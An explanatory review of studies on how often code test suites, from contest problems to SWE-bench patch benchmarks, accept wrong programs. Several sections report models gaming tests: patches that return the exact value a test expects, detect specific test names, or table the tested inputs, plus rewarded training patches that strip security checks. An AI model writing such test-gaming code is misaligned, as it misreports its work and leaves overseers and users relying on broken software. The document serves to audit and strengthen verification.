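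This cut the average from about 107 tests per problem to about 20, while the share of wrong programs detected fell only from 95.6% to 94.7%. TACO's original tests detected 89.3%; nearly 40% of its problems had five tests or fewer. Tests made by the EvalPlus method detected at most 66.2%, so mutation that works for short functions transfers poorly to contest problems. Models wrote all the wrong programs in this comparison, which makes it more relevant to training than one based on human errors. However, Ye and colleagues used the same method to produce the programs for selecting tests and the programs for measuring them, which favors the reduced suite. They also don't report how often the tests accept correct programs, so a test that wrongly rejected everything would have scored well.

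Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced another method, SAGA, in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*. They showed that test suites with few, similar tests inflate measured performance and distort the reward. According to Shi and colleagues, SAGA relies on human experts to analyze programs and construct counterexamples, which separates correct from incorrect programs well but is hard to scale.

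CodeHacker automates that expert work, starting from a specific wrong program. Its name comes from some Codeforces contests, where contestants can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input that makes it fail. Shi and colleagues compared the CodeContests+ verdicts with the official ones, found about 6,000 submissions on which they differed, and targeted the wrong programs that the CodeContests+ tests had accepted.

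A model reads the target program and guesses its weakness. It can test the guess by running the program on a small input, such as a graph with two unconnected pieces. It can also calculate how many steps the program would need in the worst case, or whether some value would overflow a 64-bit integer. It then writes a generator for the full-sized input. An attack counts only if the input is legal, the reference solution handles it correctly and the target program fails.

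One of the generators targets a weakness that random tests are unlikely to find. Some programs compare long strings using a short number (a hash) calculated from each, and give wrong answers if two different strings have the same hash. With 4 billion possible hashes, it takes about 75,000 random strings to have a 50% chance that two share a hash. For some common hash functions, the generator can directly calculate two strings with the same hash. Only about 0.4% of submissions were vulnerable to this attack, but it made all of them fail.

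The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, found counterexamples for 64.8% of the known wrong programs when allowed to reason at length and 23.8% when not. GPT-5-Mini found them for 51.4%, or 46.6% when it could not revise failed attempts. Writing a good counterexample is evidently hard in itself, since even the best model failed on about a third of the programs.

### Accuracy on human submissions

Wang and colleagues call a test suite good if it accepts at least 90% of the correct submissions and rejects at least 90% of the wrong ones. CodeContests+, with an average of 98 tests per problem, met this standard on almost twice as many problems as CodeContests, which has an average of 101. With only 25 tests per problem, CodeContests+ still met it on over 80% more problems than CodeContests. Since CodeContests+ did not use more tests, the improvement came from better ones. Wang and colleagues publish both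 rates for every problem so that users can drop those with unreliable tests.

Shi and colleagues compared five test suites on 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, using human submissions in C++. Half of the problems have a single right output, and the other half need a special checker. CodeContests++ is CodeContests+ with the tests from CodeHacker added. The last column for each kind of problem shows Youden's index, calculated from the two rates.

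| Suite | Single output: accepts correct | Rejects wrong | Index | Special checker: accepts correct | Rejects wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 99.0% | 76.3% | 0.75 | 84.7% | 77.7% | 0.62 |
| HardTests | 98.3% | 79.3% | 0.78 | 86.6% | 75.4% | 0.62 |
| TACO | 96.5% | 83.7% | 0.80 | 82.7% | 85.5% | 0.68 |
| CodeContests+ | 96.0% | 85.7% | 0.82 | 96.6% | 84.0% | 0.81 |
| CodeContests++ | 95.9% | 96.3% | 0.92 | 96.4% | 96.1% | 0.92 |

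The table makes the older suites look better than their published versions, because Shi and colleagues first removed illegal inputs from every suite and used their own corrected checkers for the problems that need them. This explains how CodeContests can accept 99% of correct programs here when Wang and colleagues found thousands of problems on which it accepted almost none. Anyone who trained on the published data used the unrepaired suites. Under the stricter validators that Shi and colleagues used, 71.4% of the inputs in CodeContests were legal, compared with 81.8% in TACO, 97.3% in HardTests and 99.7% in CodeContests+.

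The 96% in the last row may overstate how often the tests would reject new wrong programs, because CodeHacker designed its inputs to break wrong submissions from the same collection. CodeContests+ had accepted 14% of wrong programs. If CodeHacker broke 65% of those, the rejection rate would rise to about 95% even if the new tests caught nothing else. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the programs it targeted.

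Shi and colleagues also argue that a somewhat lower acceptance rate is a good sign, because it shows that programs previously marked as correct contain hidden errors. Experts examined 600 of the new inputs and found all of them legal, which supports their argument. But the new tests lowered the rate by only about 0.2 points. CodeContests+ already rejected nearly 4% of the programs marked as correct, and it is unclear from Shi and colleagues' argument whether those programs or the tests were wrong.

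### Programs written by models

During training, tests check programs written by a model, and models make different mistakes from people. He et al. studied programs by both. They had three models write 10 programs for each of 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, another contest site. To find out which programs were correct, they submitted the Codeforces programs to the site and ran AtCoder's official tests on the others. The human programs were submissions to 800 Codeforces problems.

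Their main measure is precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the smallest of the three models, precision was 79.2% with HardTests, 61.0% with TACO and 51.6% with CodeContests. For human programs, precision was similar across the suites, at 79.1% with HardTests, 81.5% with TACO and 77.9% with CodeContests. In Shi and colleagues' table, TACO also rejects more wrong human programs than HardTests does. However, HardTests accepted far more of the correct human programs than TACO (93.0% against 80.8%).

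The hacking inputs account for much of the difference. Adding them raised precision by 14.5 points for the small model's programs but by only 2.3 points for human programs. He and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' greater tendency to write slow programs. An evaluation that used only human submissions would have made the hacking inputs seem barely useful. Their benefit also varies by model, with a gain of just 2 points for programs by GPT-4o, the strongest of the three.

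The tests from CodeHacker modestly lowered the scores of recent models. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its accepted programs failed the new tests. Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning dropped from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its accepted programs failed. The inputs were designed to break programs written by humans, so these figures may understate how many of the models' accepted programs are wrong.

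Precision also depends on problem difficulty, because fewer attempts at hard problems are correct to begin with. At the error rates of CodeContests+ on problems with a single output, 87% of accepted programs would be correct if half of a model's attempts were correct, but only 26% would be if 5% of the attempts were correct. The error rates of CodeContests++ would raise that 26% only to 58%. Results from He and colleagues follow this pattern. With HardTests, precision for the 7-billion-parameter model was 95% on the easiest problems and 56% on the hardest. On the hardest problems, precision was 18% with the tests of TACO and 11% with those of CodeContests.

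## How often do the tests of real software projects accept wrong fixes?

Patches to software projects get no official verdicts like those that contest sites give. Researchers instead check passing patches by comparing them with the developers' fix, often by writing new tests, or by asking the project's maintainers. Some have a model write wrong patches on purpose and see whether the tests accept them. Estimates of how often tests accept wrong fixes range from under 1% to over 50%, and much of that spread comes from how each study decides that a patch is wrong.

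Most of the studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after 93 developers screened them. The developers looked for vague issues and for tests that reject valid fixes, but not for tests that accept wrong fixes.

### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches by three systems (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that the project's other test files check. When Wang and colleagues ran all of a project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed a test that the developers' fix passed. This figure leaves out tests that fail at random and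 tests of coding conventions, and it is hard to dispute because the projects' developers wrote the tests. One of the failing patches, for the web framework Django, encoded session data in a form that Django's own decoder couldn't read.

To find errors that no existing test catches, the same team built PatchDiff. It looks for functions that lead to the changed code and that the developers' tests call directly. A language model is then given both patches and writes a test that should pass with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps it if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. On the 133 patches where the team could compare the tools, PatchDiff found tests for 56, while two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none.

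One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. A user had reported that creating a point with ordinary coordinates raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" if automatic evaluation was off. CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the reported error and the tests passed, but SymPy then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed this with a test that creates such a point.

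A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not judge the other 51 because the issues did not specify the behavior on which the patches differed. In one case, a user could not save a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib with Python's pickle format. Both fixes made saving possible, but only the developers' fix made the figure's canvas available after reloading, and the issue did not specify whether it should be.

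Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample and the failures of the existing tests that 11% of passing patches are wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. The choice between these figures depends on how much a vague issue requires of a patch, which more testing cannot settle.

In 21 of the 77 cases in the sample, the difference came from a change that the language model made and the developers did not. In only 4 did it come from something the model left out. By contrast, GenProg, the older repair tool that Qi and colleagues studied, passed weak tests mainly by deleting functionality.

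### Adding tests to the benchmark

PatchDiff writes its tests for one patch at a time. Two related projects add tests to the benchmark itself, where they can grade any later patch. The first, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the issue, the original tests and the project's code, choose where new tests belonged and write them. If the developers' fix and a passing patch gave different results, two people examined the case. They found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. One task was to make the plotting library seaborn handle missing data when fitting a curve to x and y values. The original test covered only data with values missing from both x and y, so it accepted a patch that raised an error when only x had missing values.

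On those 26 tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. On 23 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of more self-contained bug fixes, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong. Both percentages exclude tasks whose tests seemed adequate, so they overstate the rates for the full benchmarks. The second project later ran the UTBoost tests on 11,041 passing patches from all of SWE-bench Verified, and 105 (just under 1%) failed.

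A verifier that misreads test results can accept a wrong patch even when its tests would have caught it. Yu and colleagues also found such errors in SWE-bench, which extracts each test's name and outcome from a log by matching text patterns. Some logs spread one test over two lines, and for one Django test SWE-bench recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Correcting such errors changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches, nearly as many as the new tests did.

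The second project has the same first author but uses a more aggressive method. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5, the developers' fix as well as the issue. The model writes tests, then loosens any that depend on details of that particular fix, such as an exact error message. It also adds tests for lines connected to the change that no test runs yet. Next, it writes altered versions of the developers' fix that still pass the original tests, and three models vote on whether each version behaves the same as the fix. The model then adds tests to catch faulty versions that pass the new tests, and loosens any tests that equivalent versions fail.

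The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on the public leaderboard. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The first tests, written from the issue and the fix, accounted for most of the effect and rejected at least one passing patch on 190 tasks. Adding coverage raised that to only 198 tasks, while the altered fixes raised it to 251. Targeting plausible mistakes therefore helped more than running more of the code, as it did with contest problems.

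Systems lost an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers four programming languages. Yu and colleagues conclude that a difficult benchmark can still have weak tests. This is plausible, but they sampled only tasks that at least one system had passed, which makes the loss on SWE-bench Pro look larger.

The team describes all the rejected patches as incorrect, which may be too strong. When they inspected the new tests by hand, they found that the tests for 53 tasks still required details of the developers' fix. They corrected these tests, but the 53 tasks still account for 501 of the rejections. Excluding those tasks, the rejection rate is 15.2%.

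The main example in *SWE-ABS* is also debatable. The issue is a request for Django to pass the PostgreSQL database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. A new test supplies a password that is not text, and 25 patches fail because they lack the conversion. The test is relevant in practice, since a password made only of digits could well reach Django as a number, but the paper's summary of the issue includes no such case.

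The SWE-ABS team examined 100 rejected patches and assigned each an error type, including 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. Wang and colleagues left two thirds of their sample undecided. SWE-ABS loosens tests that depend on incidental details, so more of the patches it rejects may be clearly wrong. The two teams may also have differed in how readily they used the developers' fix as the standard when the issue didn't specify the correct behavior.

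### Asking a model for wrong patches

The patches in these studies came from systems that were trying to solve the task. A model in training may eventually find by chance any patch that earns the reward, so it also matters whether the tests accept patches written to pass without solving the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured this on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. The first attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and proposed up to three wrong patches per task.

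Of the 127 patches proposed with enough confidence, 25 passed, on 14 tasks. Some blatantly targeted the tests. In one task, Django had to return binary data from a database correctly, and the patch always returned the fixed value that the test expected. Another patch inspected the list of running functions and changed the program's behavior only if it found the names of two particular tests.

The first version of the audit, in June 2026, counted all 14 tasks as "hackable", a rate of 28.6%. For the November version, Rajan compared each passing patch with the developers' fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs that another model had chosen. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had been asked for a wrong patch but passed only with the developers' fix, in one case with `return None` in place of `return`. Counting only the other 11 tasks as hackable lowers the rate to 11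 of 49, or 22.4%.

This mistake is easy to make when a fix is short. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger attacker, reproduced the developers' fix in 28 of 91 passing patches when it had seen none of it. When it had seen the excerpt and could avoid it, it reproduced the fix in only 6 of 141. Rajan notes that the model may also have memorized some of the fixes, since the benchmark is public.

With the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches for 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. Sonnet 4 had attacked the same tests, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Without the excerpt, the average was 32.0%. This setup is closer to training, where the model does not see the developers' fix, although Sonnet 5.5 still saw tests that are normally hidden.

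All these rates count any difference from the developers' fix, including some that few people would call errors. For example, in a Django issue about an empty list of fields, the developers' fix handles any empty collection, while one of the attacker's patches handles only an empty list. Counting only patches that differ from the developers' fix on an input described in the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

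This stricter count misses some real errors. For example, one patch works only if the database has the name used in the test, but the comparison found no difference on an input from the issue. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's patches and judged that the tests for 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had accepted a real hack. Nobody has read Sonnet 5.5's differing patches in this way.

### Do hackable tasks raise scores?

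If weak tests inflate scores, models should do better on hackable tasks. Rajan checked this using the results of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. The submissions' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. (The match with the audit's original rate is a coincidence.) The gap was in the same direction for 130 of the 134 submissions. However, they all attempted the same 49 tasks, so a few tasks among the 28 that were easier than rated would raise the pass rates of nearly all the submissions.

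That seems to explain most of the gap. Sonnet 5.5 had passed 32 tasks, counting both right and wrong patches, and comparing those 32 with the rest gives almost the same gap, 27.1 points. Models tend to be able to pass the same tasks. After combining three attack runs, Rajan still found a larger gap for hackable tasks than for random sets of equally passable ones. Only 1.4% of the random sets matched it. But the attacker had hacked 35 of the 39 tasks it could pass in any run, so only four passable tasks were left for comparison.

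The comparison cannot show that any submission passed with a wrong patch, because it uses only the scores. It is also a poor check on the audit. The original 14 tasks, including three false alarms, produced a gap of 14.1 points in the expected direction for 123 of the 134 submissions. Removing the false alarms reduced the gap to 7.6 points, and random sets of tasks of similar difficulty produced a gap at least that large a quarter of the time.

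### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan then applied the comparison to patches that had already been used in training. The SWE-smith team, which built one of the public training collections, released 5,016 recorded attempts that it had used to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The team had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests, and the model learned by imitating these attempts. A wrong patch that passed the tests would also earn the reward if the same tests were used in reinforcement learning.

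The comparison gave a result for 873 patches, one per task, from 12 projects. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes. The model Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed these 169 patches and judged 60 of them, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. It judged 91 to be harmless, for example because they returned results in another order, and 18 to be unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

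A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and flagged 32 others, so the share of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labeled any of the cases. Rajan had excluded fixes identical to the reference fix, so the share of wrong fixes in the full training set should be slightly lower.

Some of the wrong fixes would be troubling in a real project. One removed a login service's checks for HTTPS and signature methods. Another checked for the random seeds used in the test and returned answers from a table.

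Two other collections had lower rates. In R2E-Gym, the first model judged 26 of 485 rewarded patches (5.4%) to be wrong. In Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, a stricter review found 9 of 384 (2.3%) to be wrong, but it left many differing patches unexamined. For two of the nine, the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same change, so a patch could ignore the issue and still pass.

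### Attacks on newer benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is old, and later benchmarks might have better tests. Rajan gave Sonnet 5.5 two attempts at each task, one with only the information an ordinary agent would have and one with access to the tests. An attack counted as successful only if the patch passed the task's tests but failed a new test that the reference solution passed.

On SWE-bench Pro V2, which its maintainers released after a large repair effort, the attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of these tasks asked for a program that rewrites database queries, and the attacker supplied a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The tests for another 35 tasks accepted a patch that Rajan could not classify, so the true number of successes may be above 23. On DeepSWE, another 2026 benchmark of software tasks, the attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which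 poses problems to solve at a command line, they succeeded on 2 of 62, and only when the attacker had read the tests.

These figures describe what the tests permit. Rajan also examined what models submit when they are trying to solve the task, using 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models, and 542 of them differed from the reference on something the instructions required. Two models independently classified 47 of those 542 as wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of all the passing patches. Rajan treats this as a lower bound. Another audit, TestJack, used different models and a different rule for confirming errors, and rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined.

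### Repairing the tests

A test added to reject a wrong patch found in an audit may itself be wrong. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests and first ran each one on the developers' fix, the one patch known to be correct. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. One of these expected a function that escapes special characters in HTML to decode them instead. Others used a wrong import path or passed the same argument twice.

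A test that accepts the correct fix may also accept a wrong one. Rajan had a model judge whether each test would reject the wrong patch it targeted, then ran the tests. Of the 42 runnable tests that had passed the first check and that the model endorsed, 16 accepted both the right and the wrong patch. In a version of the experiment without the first check, the model judged 7 of 8 hackable tasks to be repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

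The audit's own software also had silent faults. A later experiment had overwritten the file of wrong patches, changing 19 of the 20 patches targeted by the repair runs that used the first check. The small number of confirmed repairs in those runs is partly due to this bookkeeping error.

Rajan's later procedure accepts a new test only if it passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong patch. A second pass through the SWE-smith data had raised the number of wrong fixes to 324, and the procedure produced tests for 290 of them. It also produced a test for every successful attack on the newer benchmarks. Models can evidently write useful tests if the results of running the code determine which ones to keep. But neither condition checks whether a different correct patch would pass the test, which was the problem with the 53 SWE-ABS tasks.

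### What maintainers would merge

People who know a project can judge a patch by standards other than the developers' fix. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without being told whether a model or a person had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. METR asked the maintainers to decide whether they would merge each patch as it stood, overlooking any missing tests.

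Maintainers also reject good code. To allow for this, METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The models' average score was 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests before this correction, and 24.2 points lower after it. These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote an acceptable patch for about 23%, or 33% after correction. The maintainers thus accepted roughly 40% of the patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

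METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing patches, even after the correction. The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Given sampling error alone, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so the corrected gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where one maintainer reviewed every patch.

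A badly written patch that does what the issue asks is still correct, so passing it is not a false positive even if maintainers reject it for style. METR had the maintainers record their main reason for rejecting each patch: it failed to do its job, broke other code or was of poor quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would once have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

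Maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted a patch as a success if this estimate was above 80%, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. Minor style objections therefore cannot explain the whole gap, although serious style problems could also lower a maintainer's estimate.

The models had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after review, so METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do.

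### Comparing the rates

| Study | Sample | What counts against the tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff | 877 passing patches | Fails one of the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| | Same patches | Behaves differently from the developers' fix | 29.6% |
| | Same patches, estimated partly from 77 inspected | Wrong on inspection or fails other tests | about 11% |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | 584 passing patches on 26 tasks with weak tests | Fails a new test that people reviewed | 15.7% |
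| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 11,041 passing patches | Fails a strengthened test | 19.8% |
| Rajan, attacks by Sonnet 4 | 49 tasks | Accepts a patch that differs from the developers' fix | 22.4% of tasks |
| Attacks by Sonnet 5.5 | Same tasks | Same criterion | 57.8% of tasks |
| Attacks on SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 tasks | Accepts a patch that fails a verified new test | 23% of tasks |
| SWE-smith training data | 873 rewarded patches | Differs on a case the issue describes | 19.4% |
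| | Same patches | A model judges the fix wrong | 6.9% |
| DeepSWE leaderboard | 1,344 passing patches | Several model reviews agree that the fix is wrong | 0.9% |
| METR | 265 passing patches | Maintainers would not merge it, after correction | about half |

An average of these rates would have no clear meaning because some are shares of patches and others are shares of tasks, and a task counts as hackable if even one of several attempts passes the tests. The two kinds of rate can differ widely even with a single set of tests. SWE-ABS rejected 19.8% of patches but rejected at least one patch on 50.2% of tasks. Several studies also use the same 500 tasks, so their results are not independent.

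As with contest programs, the share of passing patches that are wrong also depends on how often the model solves the task correctly. The most useful figure for a training run would be the share of rewarded patches that are wrong, measured on the run's own tasks and measured again as the model changes. Rajan's 6.9% comes closest, but it comes from a fixed set of attempts by models that were not learning from those tests at the time.

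## How are verified task sets made, and why have they needed repair?

Tests from a merged change can reject correct fixes as well as accept wrong ones. A "verified" task set is usually one that people have checked for tests that are too strict and issues too vague to act on. OpenAI screened SWE-bench this way in 2024. In February 2026 it reported that many faults remained and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set from the data company Scale AI. Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, and in October Scale AI released a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro.

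### Screening SWE-bench by hand

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because some SWE-bench tasks seemed nearly impossible to solve. In one, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument. The natural fix is to make the function obey the argument, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning with exact wording. The project's developers had settled that wording in a discussion the model could not see.

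OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labeled. Three developers then labeled each task on whether the issue described the problem well enough and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. The labels ran from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 meant no fault or a minor one, and 2 and 3 meant a fault serious enough to discard the task.

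OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels, so one developer could remove a task. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks under this rule or because developers reported a few other serious faults. Developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, so at least 31% were flagged for both. The overlap makes sense because when a test requires a detail that the issue omits, a reviewer can blame either the issue or the test. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour and picking the rest at random.

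OpenAI accepted that the rule would likely discard some sound tasks too. The best score for its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

Neither question covered tests that accept wrong fixes, though a developer who noticed such a test could report it in a free-text field. The label meant only that none of three developers had reported a serious fault. The procedure did not require anyone to write a different fix and run the tests on it. The SWE-bench website makes the broader claim that the reviewers ensured the test patches were correct.

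Even this level of checking is expensive. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which describes an automated labeling tool, estimates that human labeling costs about $100 and takes just over an hour per task. The tool's developers built a benchmark for it using only the human labels on which all annotators had agreed, and they still had to remove errors by hand.

### The tasks that models kept failing

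The research organization Epoch AI once judged SWE-bench Verified to have a relatively low error rate. By early 2026, the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were causing the slow progress.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, where such faults should be rarer because o3 could pass the tests reliably.

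Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they enforced details of one particular fix. For example, a user filed an issue requesting that Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, read type hints. The developers' fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention that function, so a working fix without it fails at the import.

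In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behavior the description left out. For example, a merged change to SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` resolved three issues. The benchmark took its description from only one of them but kept the tests for all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Some models passed such tests anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it correctly recalled the parameter being introduced around Django 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or task details from memory. A high score could therefore partly reflect what a model had seen in training, and OpenAI stopped reporting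 scores on the benchmark.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) independently estimates how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have overly strict tests. Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models from different companies the issue and the tests for each task, without the developers' fix, and flagged the task if both models judged that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. Correcting for the two error rates barely changes that figure, but the tasks with known answers were clear cases, and the method may be less accurate on borderline ones.

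Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the disputed requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so for comparison they made the same model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, where 29% of the failed patches passed. The higher rate on flagged tasks supports the flags, but it does not prove that every newly accepted patch is correct. One loosened test would accept any absolute path that names Pylint, including a wrong one.

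### Writing down what the tests require

SWE-bench Pro was designed to prevent these faults by giving models more information. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, and a typical reference solution changes 107 lines in four files. People rewrote each problem statement and added a list of requirements based on what the tests check. Where a task involved new functions or classes, they also listed the names that the tests use. Such a list would have given a model the name `get_annotation`.

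Reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad, and engineers ran the reference solution several times to find tests with unstable results. Deng and colleagues called every task "human-verified", which meant more than it had for SWE-bench Verified because people had edited the tasks as well as judged them. But the people who wrote the requirements could consult the reference solution and the tests, so they could easily forget to state something they already knew, such as the particular value a function must return.

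OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks after examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks in parallel. In the first review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, ran tests and studied the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before reading the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

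The engineers and the agents chose overlapping fault categories in 74% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports this as general agreement, but the figure measures only agreement about what was wrong with a task. They differed less on whether a task was broken at all, since "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% lies between the engineers' and the agents' results. That figure is based on the assumption that the 445 tasks the filter did not flag are sound, which neither group checked.

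Many of the faults were familiar. In a task from the book catalog Open Library, the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI called this kind of mismatch "wide tests" in February and "underspecified prompts" in July, which shifted the implied fix from changing the test to changing the description.

### How Scale AI repaired the set

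*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of the 731 public tasks. It defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. An early automated audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them until about 700 of the 731 passed a repeat of the audit. Two further audits still flagged 200 tasks.

In one of these audits, a language model agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, looking for unstated requirements, contradictions, leaked answers and changes that no test checked. After a person reviewed the results, 161 tasks remained flagged. In the other audit, Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Another model then studied each failed run and decided whether the agent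 or the task was at fault. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first audit had missed.

One of those failures came from vuls, a program that scans computers for vulnerable software. The instruction was to use the name of an application's directory if vuls could not read the application's own name. Two of the agents did so and reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test expected `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending, a step the instruction did not mention.

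Twenty-three engineers then judged every flag, each working in a programming language they used professionally. This took 404 hours, about two per flagged task. For each claimed fault, they recorded whether it was real and cited the relevant line. They required the instruction to state any behavior that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to implement it. They edited faulty instructions and set aside tasks with faulty tests. Many flags were false alarms, especially claims that an instruction gave away the solution.

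The engineers tested their edits by blind re-implementation. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a program from the edited instruction alone. The edit was kept only if that program passed the hidden tests. Both earlier sets lacked this check, which can reveal gaps in an instruction that someone who knows the answer might miss.

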